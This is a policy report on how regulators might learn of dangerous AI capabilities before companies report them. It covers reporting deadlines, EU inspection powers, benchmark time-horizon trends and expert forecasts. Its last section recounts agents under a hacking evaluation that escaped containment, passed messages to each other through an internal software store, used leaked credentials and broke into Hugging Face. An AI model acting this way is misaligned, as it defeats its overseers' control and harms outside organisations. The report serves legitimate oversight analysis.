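# How a regulator can notice a dangerous AI capability before the company reports it

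## What can a regulator see if the company says nothing?

Governments that oversee advanced AI get most of their information about it from the companies that build it. The company trains the model, runs the first tests, watches its own staff use it and keeps the records of customers' use. A public authority usually learns these things later, and in summary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The American think tank CNAS (2025) found technical expertise concentrated in a handful of companies, with the government "playing catch-up".

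A regulator could check a company's account against five sources: trends in benchmark scores (results on standard tests), incident reports, alerts from researchers and company staff, data on how people use models, and tests the regulator runs itself. In this report, a "provider" is the company that develops an AI model and supplies or uses it. A "regulator" is any public body charged with overseeing AI risks, although some of these bodies only test or advise and cannot compel anyone.

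### Capability, tendency and harm

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into defended computer systems, whether or not it has done so. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a set of voluntary commitments that providers can use to show that they comply with EU law. It lists capabilities separately from "propensities", which are a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways. The capabilities it lists include offensive cyber skills, help with chemical or biological weapons, evading human oversight and automating AI research. The propensities include lawlessness, collusion with other models and harmful resistance to a change of goals.

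A model that can find and exploit a flaw in a hospital's network may have that capability on the day training ends. Whether it would attack without instruction depends on its tendencies. Harm to the hospital is a separate event, which happens only if a person, or the model acting by itself, carries out the attack.

A regulator that waits for harm will learn of the capability late, and a year without incidents is weak evidence that the capability is absent. Nobody may have asked the model to do the dangerous thing, or the version on sale may refuse. Tests can also miss a capability, because their results depend on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, larger budgets or further training to get a model to show the most it can do. The Code's definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately under-performing.

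### From training to public release

Training a frontier model leaves large physical traces. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that it may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, and notes that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. An outsider can track who is building such sites and buying chips. This can reveal that a company could train a large model, but not what the model can do. The traces are much smaller once training ends, because the finished model can run on a few chips and the parameters of the leading published models fit into about one terabyte.

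Internal deployment comes next, often long before any customer sees the model. This is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Kwon and Casper (2026) write in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that staff may work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Staff may also let a model read private code, change experimental code or launch training runs, permissions that no outside customer gets. Yet, by their account, outsiders get no signals from internal deployment, because there are no user reviews, independent tests or analyses by rivals. They contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before testing begins.

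In the summer of 2026, however, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic got into the systems of outside organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, as *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) describes. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported a similar disclosure by Meta in August. An internal model can therefore leave evidence on another organisation's computers, but only when containment fails, and a regulator should know about the model before then.

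In a limited release, the provider gives the model to customers, partners or testers it selects, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. These outsiders can see what the model produces, but the provider's contracts may restrict what they can tell others.

Once a company releases a model publicly, anyone with an account can use it, and ordinary users, academics, journalists and competitors can report what they find, whatever the company discloses. But the public version usually has safeguards, so an outside tester may see less than an employee saw months earlier. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters the company publishes, are the exception. Anyone can run them, test them and try to remove their safeguards, and the company cannot take them back once they are published.

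### What providers must report, and by when

EU law sets the earliest reporting deadline. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure computation. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text of the EU AI Act as of July 2026, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that the model will meet it. A provider that plans a large training run should therefore give notice before the run ends. It may argue in the same notification that the model is an exception and poses no such risk. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

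Computation is an imperfect measure of capability, and it gets worse with time. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slow rate, a capability that requires 3 × 10^25 operations today would require 10^25 after one year and about 3.3 × 10^24 after two, well below the threshold. At the fast rate, it would require 5 × 10^23 after one year. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it first has to learn that the model exists and is that capable.

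Providers that sign the Code must also give their safety framework to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules, within five business days of approving it. The framework includes the provider's own estimate of when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now, which a regulator can rarely get elsewhere. The detailed Model Report, with evaluation results, is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may submit the full report up to 15 business days later, with an interim version in the meantime.

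Article 55 of the Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A serious incident is an event involving a model that caused grave harm and that the provider must report by law. The Code sets specific deadlines in days, shown in the table below, and asks for updates at least every four weeks until the provider has resolved the matter. It uses "near miss" for a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. A signatory must take near misses into account when it reassesses risk, but a near miss alone does not trigger the reporting deadlines.

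California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives providers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their own internal use. New York's RAISE Act contains similar duties with a shorter deadline of 72 hours. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

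| Duty | Recipient | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: notice of a model above 10^25 operations | European Commission | Two weeks after the model meets the threshold, or the provider learns that it will | In force |
| EU Code: Model Report | AI Office | By market release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Applies to signatories |
| EU Code: first report of a serious incident | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cyber breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Applies to signatories |
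| SB 53: critical safety incident | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force |
| RAISE Act: critical safety incident | New York Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |

The starting point of each incident-reporting deadline matters as much as its length, because a company is not late if it has not yet noticed an incident or decided that one occurred. Under the Code, the deadline runs from the day the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, or suspects it with reasonable likelihood. In New York, the 72 hours run from the developer's determination that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

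These laws give outsiders some role in bringing incidents to light. Signatories of the Code must look for incidents in police reports, the press, social media and research papers, and must tell users and business customers about any direct reporting channels. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, New York's new office will have to set up a way for members of the public to report incidents too. Every report must state whether the incident was associated with a model's internal use.

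### Voluntary arrangements in the United States and Britain

The US federal government relies on agreements with developers. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department, announced on 5 May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it evaluate their models before release. A presidential order of 2 June encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026).

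The order also called for a framework for voluntary reviews of models. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, but did not publish it. On 9 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asked the president in a letter to release it. Unless it is published, outsiders cannot check what the government asks to see or what happens when a company declines.

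The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, adds another set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. An auditor can correct a company's account of itself, but the company hires the auditor, so the regulator still gets its information through a relationship that the company controls.

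Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models and publishes research, also works by agreement with providers and cannot compel access.

### What the European Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including through fines. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

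*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider for the documents it must keep under the Act, and for any further information needed to assess compliance. Each request must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Under Article 92, the European Commission can also examine the model itself if the information it has obtained is insufficient to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a qualified alert (a reasoned warning from the EU's scientific panel). It may appoint independent experts to carry out the examination.

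The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out how deep such an examination may go. Investigators may ask for the source code, the model's parameters, the infrastructure that hosts it, the means to inspect and alter the system's state while it runs, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. They may also require the provider to switch off logging of their activity, which makes it harder for the company to learn what the regulator is worried about. When choosing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, it may keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding of infringement, before formal proceedings open.

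The first known use of these powers came within weeks. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said on 14 October that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites. Both had already volunteered documents about the summer's intrusions, which the AI Office had judged insufficient. On paper, the Commission can see almost anything an employee can, but in this case it began asking after the companies' models had broken into other organisations.

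### The circular problem of internal deployment

Kwon and Casper identify a problem with overseeing internal models that stronger powers do not solve. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls within its jurisdiction, then compels disclosure, assesses compliance and enforces the rules. To establish jurisdiction over an internal model, it needs to know how much computation went into the model, what the model can do and who uses it for what, but it has no authority to compel disclosure of those facts until it has established jurisdiction.

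The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in the US in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI systems to hand over code, training data and model parameters on request. But officials cannot send a developer a request unless they know the law covers that developer. The bill's main penalty, a ban on deployment without compliance, applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody. A company could run a powerful model internally for years in breach of the law, and nobody outside would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

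New York will require large developers to register by filing a disclosure statement and renewing it every two years. The state will then know which companies to watch, but not which models they run. The quarterly summaries under both state laws provide more information, but they contain the company's conclusions without the evaluation data behind them. Neither law defines the "extensive" internal use that triggers a risk review. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January and then retrains daily through February, adding tools as it goes. By March the model's abilities may have changed substantially, but if the company judged each change immaterial, it would not have had to disclose anything in between.

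Lawyers and researchers dispute how far the EU AI Act covers models that a company has not released. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act does not cover models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the Commission's FAQ counts a model as placed on the market if the company uses it in internal processes essential to a product or service for others. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that the Act's exception for purely internal use does not extend to systemic-risk models. Kwon and Casper conclude that most models in operational use inside a company would be covered. Models still being tested are a harder case, and lawyers quoted in coverage of the October requests argue that the research exemption applies to such testing.

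Even where the law applies, the AI Office receives little documentation about a model that stays inside the company. The Code ties the detailed Model Report to market release, so for an internal model the office mainly receives the general safety framework and reports of any serious incidents.

The circular problem is less severe for well-known companies than Kwon and Casper's American example suggests. The Commission has jurisdiction over any provider with models already on the EU market, so it could ask the provider to list the larger models its staff use, and fine it for a misleading answer. The provider might argue that the question isn't necessary to assess compliance. The Commission would find it much harder to get information from a company that has released nothing in Europe, or about a model that nobody outside the company suspects exists.

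### First notice and lead time

To compare sources of warning, one needs a way to say which came first. First notice is the earliest information about a hazard that reached the regulator in a form it could act on. A rumour that "some AI" attacked a hospital would not qualify. A complaint that names the model and the date probably would. Lead time is the date of the provider's report minus the date of first notice from another source. An invented example:

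- 3 March: a hospital tells the regulator that a named model broke into its records.
- 10 March: the provider files its report, so the lead time is +7 days.

If the hospital had waited until 12 March to report, the lead time would have been −2 days, because the provider would have reported first. The lead time can be positive even if the provider followed the rules. If the provider learned of the break-in on 5 March, its report on 10 March met the Code's five-day deadline for a serious cyber breach.

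Lead time cannot be calculated if the company never reports, because there is no report date to subtract from. An average over past cases therefore leaves out the ones in which the company stayed silent for good, which are the cases where another source matters most.

### Three grades of independence

The less a source depends on the company, the better it can substitute for the company's own reports. Some information is the company's own data, and some comes from outsiders who need the company's permission to do their work. Only an independent channel, which needs neither the company's data nor its permission, would keep supplying information if the company said nothing and gave no access. Each of the five sources provides more than one of these three kinds of information.

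| Source of warning | Needs the provider's data | Needs the provider's permission | Needs neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark trends | Scores the company publishes for its own models | Scores from outside testers with early access | Scores on open-weight models |
| Incident reports | Mandatory reports by the provider | Accounts from partners bound by contract | Reports from victims, the press and the public |
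| Alerts | Warnings based on the company's published test results | Findings by researchers with special access | Staff who come forward; researchers working on open-weight models |
| Usage data | Request logs and account records | Studies of logs that the company opens to researchers | Records held by network operators and other third parties |
| The regulator's own tests | Review of the company's test results | Voluntary testing before release | Tests of open-weight models |

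Ordinary customer accounts fall between the last two columns. A regulator can buy one without asking for special treatment, but the provider can close it, change the model behind it or forbid certain tests in its terms of use. Legal compulsion is also hard to place. The Commission can order a provider to let it evaluate a model, and a refusal can lead to a fine. But the provider must still grant access, and the Commission must already know which model to evaluate.

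How much of the right-hand column a regulator can use depends on the stage the model has reached. Once a company has published a model's parameters, all five sources are available without anything further from the company. While the model runs only inside the company, benchmarks and independent tests are unavailable, which leaves an employee willing to talk, a victim who can tell what happened, and any traces the model leaves in records that other companies hold.

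## Can benchmark trends show a dangerous capability coming?

Outsiders can extrapolate from the benchmark scores of earlier models, even though they cannot test a model that stays inside the company. If progress is steady, the trend gives an estimate of when some model will reach a given capability, without any information from the company that reaches it first.

Most benchmark scores are poorly suited to anticipating a dangerous capability because they stop at 100%, and a rise from 60% to 70% does not show what the model can newly do. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues at the research non-profit METR, proposed the time horizon, a measure in more familiar units. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour should succeed about half the time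 on tasks that take a human expert an hour.

### How to estimate a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first measures how long tasks take people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, a kind of average that limits the effect of one very slow attempt. Some tasks have no reliable human times, so METR uses experts' estimates for those.

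The model then attempts the same tasks, of which there are more than a hundred, six times each. Software around the model, known as a scaffold, lets it use tools and work through many steps. Reviewers check for runs in which the model passed by cheating.

METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. The research group Epoch AI notes in *METR Time Horizons* that the curve uses the logarithm of human time, so the step from 10 to 20 minutes counts the same as the step from one hour to two. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

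Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length, and are 1 to 1 on a 60-minute task. The odds are then 2 to 1 at 30 minutes and 4 to 1, or an 80% success rate, at 15 minutes. This model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 15 minutes.

At four hours the same model would succeed 20% of the time. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and ten independent tries at 20% give an 89% chance of at least one success. Real tries are not independent, because a model tends to succeed consistently at some tasks and fail consistently at others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model may therefore be fully reliable at a particular dangerous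 task longer than its horizon.

### From horizons to a doubling time

To get a trend, testers plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

H0 is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time in months. Two horizons and the time between them are enough to calculate the doubling time: d = t / log2(H(t)/H0).

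One example is a series on hacking tasks by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex in early 2026. This is a 372-fold increase, or about 8.5 doublings. Over seven years, that is one doubling every 10 months or slightly less, close to the 9.8 months that the firm reported for the whole period. This calculation uses only the first and last models, while a proper fit also uses the models in between.

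METR found that an exponential curve fit the data for models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. A regulator who extends that curve into the future is assuming that the doubling time will stay the same, but it changed in the most closely watched series on hacking.

### The British cyber series

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on self-contained hacking tasks, in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which AISI published in December 2025, found that the length of the tasks models could complete half the time rose from under ten minutes at the start of 2023 to over an hour by the middle of 2025, doubling roughly every eight months. AISI described that doubling time as an estimated upper bound, so progress might be faster.

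By February 2026, AISI had a new estimate of the doubling time, published later in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The new estimate used an 80% success rate, but in November AISI had found eight months at both 50% and 80%, so the change of success rate does not explain the drop. The choice of period may explain some of it, because the chart in the trends report began in early 2023 and the new estimate leaves out the slower years before late 2024.

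The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months looked reliable by the usual checks. When AISI left out any single model, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed far above both trends. The suite had six tasks that AISI expected to take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted a limit on how much text the model could process. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It had made the February estimate internally, and by the time it published the figure, it was also reporting that these two models had exceeded the trend.

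### How far off the projection was

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Mythos Preview followed about 6.3 months later. A regulator who started from 16 minutes and applied the formula would have expected:

- with a doubling time of 8 months, 16 × 2^(6.3/8), or about 28 minutes;
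- with a doubling time of 4.7 months, 16 × 2^(6.3/4.7), or about 40 minutes.

A 16-minute horizon has to double 4.9 times to reach eight hours (480 minutes), which would have taken 23 months at the faster rate and 39 months at the slower one. The regulator would have expected an eight-hour horizon in the late summer of 2027 at the earliest, and perhaps not until 2029.

The calculation is only an illustration. It starts from one model, Sonnet 4.5, which may have been above or below the fitted line. It also compares an 80% horizon with raw results on six tasks, which are different measures, and AISI's uncertainty range for Mythos Preview's horizon extends very far above its estimate. AISI had few human timings for those six tasks, so the tasks may take less than eight hours. AISI had also received a newer version of Mythos Preview since its first tests, so the true interval may be longer than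 6.3 months.

None of this comes close to making the projection correct. An extra month would raise the expected horizon only from 40 minutes to about 47, and the human timings would have to be wrong by a factor of 12 for the six tasks to be 40-minute tasks. The statistical check, which left out one old model at a time, didn't reveal a problem either, since its doubling times of 4.1 and 5.0 months give horizons of 46 and 38 minutes. That check measures how much the estimate depends on each old model, but it can't show whether the next model will follow the trend.

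### Do other series agree?

Several groups have measured doubling times with much the same method. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes independent work from June 2025 that covered five sets of hacking tasks. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, with some machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

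| Series | Tasks | Success rate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Mostly software | 50% | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months |
| METR's data, as calculated by AISI | Mostly software | 80% | Since late 2024, without Mythos Preview | 4.2 months |
| Kinniment and colleagues | Mostly software | 50% | Estimate of November 2026 | About 3.6 months |
| Peters | Hacking | 50% | Estimate of June 2025 | About 5 months |
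| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Hacking | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Hacking | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 50% and 80% | Published chart starts in early 2023 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |

The estimates for recent years lie between about 3.6 and 6 months, and series that go further back give slower rates. This is decent evidence that progress sped up around 2024. It is weaker than eight independent estimates would be, because the groups tested many of the same models and used METR's method, so they could share its mistakes.

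Estimates of these horizons differ widely. Peters found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes on hacking tasks. AISI's estimate for the same period and success rate was over an hour. A law that set a threshold at "an eight-hour cyber horizon" would mean very little unless it also specified the tasks, the success rate and the computing budget.

Epoch AI found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that several measures of capability rose faster from about the time reasoning models arrived. As a possible explanation, it suggests that some tasks are well suited to reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding right answers) because a computer can check the result. Progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check. It is easy to check whether a model has broken into a test computer, but slow and expensive to check work on growing a virus in a laboratory,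 so regulators should not apply a doubling time for hacking to biology without separate evidence.

The pace may have changed again since the AISI post. In autumn 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the main finding, which is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If AI is speeding up the work that produces the next AI, the doubling time should keep shrinking, and a formula with a fixed d will give dates that are too late.

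### Short tasks, small budgets and uncertain timings

Benchmark trends are least precise for the models that a regulator should worry about most, because a test can only measure a model's horizon if the model fails some of the longer tasks. The longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours, so if a model solves nearly every task, its true horizon might be 12 hours or 100. METR had the same problem in May 2026, when it added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

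Testers can write longer tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues measured public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set. But each long task needs experts who will spend days on it. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that models were learning to hack faster than people could build tests for them. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes how AISI's hardest simulated network went from unsolved by GPT-5.6 Sol to solved in every completed run by GPT-6 Astra, which left no gradual trend to extrapolate.

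Results also depend on how much computing a model is allowed to use. AISI limited each model to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task to keep old and new models comparable, and it acknowledged that this limit understates what models can do. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. In its simulated networks, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and thought performance would probably still improve with more.

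Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. That is about 1.8 doublings, which would take ten months at the recent rate Lyptus measured, one doubling every 5.7 months. So in effect, an attacker who spends five times as much on tokens is ten months ahead of the published trend.

The human timings behind these trends are also uncertain. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertain timings and failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction,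 and counting failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, that could change the doubling time as well, but the paper did not test for this bias.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found a different problem in METR's tasks. Fithian dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it. Difficulty was then nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, and close to the usual assumption elsewhere. Moving from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If AISI's tasks follow the same pattern, Mythos Preview's jump is more surprising than the arithmetic suggests, because most of it was above 30 minutes.

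### Who runs the tests, and when

METR publishes a model's horizon only once the model is public and METR is confident in its estimate. Running the tests usually takes at least one or two weeks. METR has limited staff and does not promise to cover every important model. Its May 2026 update listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as having no horizon yet. A regulator who relied on METR's chart would have found no estimate for one of the two models that broke AISI's trend.

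AISI can sometimes test earlier, as it did with Mythos Preview, but only because the company lets it. Such access may come with limits on what the evaluator can publish. Under the terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, while METR could share its broad conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had been made. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. A regulator reading the report therefore gets METR's judgement of the trend inside the company, but not the data needed to plot that trend.

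Many other scores come from the companies themselves. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by the model's developer, says that Beam scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virus experiments. Human experts scored 21.1%. The developer used the test's recommended format, so there is no particular reason to doubt the number. But a company that runs a test also decides how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities and whether to publish the result. It could hide a capability without falsifying a score by leaving out the test or making little effort to elicit the capability.

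Companies also hold the best evidence on whether the tests match real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. His criticism has some merit, and METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that models do worse on messy ones. The criticism matters less for hacking than for research or management, because an attack clearly succeeds or fails. Still, AISI's hacking tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack needs, and AISI does not claim that its horizons apply to defended systems.

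### What happened when experts guessed the date

Many dangerous capabilities have no long series of benchmark scores, so governments ask experts instead. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

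In the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists. The median expert did not expect AI to do so until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, to compare models with the virologists, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025.

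The typical respondent thought the event was more than five years away, but it happened within about four months of the survey's opening. A government that had planned around the median forecast would still have been preparing for the event years after it happened.

Test data might have helped the forecasters. A model first outperformed human experts on AISI's troubleshooting questions in chemistry and biology in mid-2024, months before the survey began. The survey concerned different questions, and matching the best team of virologists is harder than beating PhD-level experts on average. But a forecaster who knew AISI's result would have had good reason to doubt a date after 2030.

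Forecasters can also expect a capability too early. In August 2025 Active Site asked the institute to collect forecasts for a randomised trial in which novices did laboratory work with or without AI. The institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they expected 27% of the novices with AI to succeed, and 5% did. AISI found a larger effect in its own work, where novices with AI completed some hard laboratory tasks. Together, the two surveys suggest that experts were too slow to expect high test scores and too quick to expect those scores to turn into practical skill. A regulator therefore needs one forecast date for high test scores and another for practical skill.

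### Using a date range

To prepare, a regulator can use the formula to estimate the time until models reach a chosen horizon T: t = d × log2(T/H0). The starting horizon H0 can be 27 hours, METR's figure for public models in November 2026. If T is a month of full-time work, about 160 hours, it is 2.6 doublings away. With a doubling time d of 3.6 months, models would reach it in about nine months, in August 2027. With the seven months that METR first estimated, they would take about 18 months, until May 2028.

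Mythos Preview is a reason to start the range earlier. It solved the eight-hour tasks after roughly a quarter of the time that the faster trend implied. If that happened again, a model would reach the 160-hour mark in February 2027. The range would then run from early 2027 to the middle of 2028, which is wide but still enough to decide what to start now. Writing harder tests, hiring people who can run them, and getting hospitals and power companies to fix old software all take many months and are worth doing whichever company reaches the mark first.

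The European Commission can also compare the range with the forecasts of higher-risk models that providers submit under the Code of Practice. If a company's date is a year later than the public trend implies, the AI Office can ask why. If providers stopped publishing scores, testers could keep the trend up to date by using ordinary customer accounts and open-weight models, although open-weight models run some months behind.

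Benchmark trends cannot give a regulator first notice of a particular model. The trend describes the best models that outsiders have tested, and a company may use a model internally for months before anyone else sees it. If that gap were three months and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the best internal model would on average have a horizon about 1.8 times as long as the best public one. A regulator could correct its chart for this gap, but it still would not know which company had such a model, or whether one of them had just made another jump like Mythos Preview.

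## Do incident reports reach the regulator before the company does?

An incident report describes one event on one date, so unlike a benchmark trend, it can identify a particular model. But it comes only after something has gone wrong. Whether it still reaches the regulator before the company's own account depends on who notices the damage and whether they can tell which model caused it.

The best-documented case is the intrusion into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of two models running as agents, meaning that they could act through software tools. The agents got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards reduced. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI used only internally and did not intend to release.

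### Warnings inside OpenAI

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's 26 August technical report. The earliest trace is a file that agents wrote on 20 April to an internal software store meant only for fetching packages. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking other agents for a file it was missing. Others found the note and added their own, and agents began using the store to exchange messages. On 13 May an agent looking for the same file used a Hugging Face user's credential that was already exposed online.

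Agents reached the internet through the software store around 26 May. Staff first noticed problems at about the same time, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.

A month later, on 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and saw that the agents were using the message board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the store offline. The next day responders found that an intruder had administrator control of the store, and they took the store down. On 6 July OpenAI reported the underlying flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

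It is hard to say when OpenAI as a company knew about the message board. One team had seen it in May and on-call responders had seen it in June, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that it existed or why it mattered. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) describes these sightings as missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

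If an on-call engineer knows the relevant facts but thinks the matter is under control, the company may not consider itself aware of anything reportable, and its reporting deadline does not start. Near misses do not start the deadline either, and the events of May and June probably looked like near misses at most. A regulator relying on incident reports would have had no reason to expect one before July.

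### Hugging Face found the intruder but not the model

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on Thursday 16 July. The company had detected an intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July at the earliest. The intruder had already moved through several of its internal systems over the weekend. A system that uses AI to sort security alerts had flagged the intrusion. By Thursday the company had fixed the weaknesses, replaced the stolen credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

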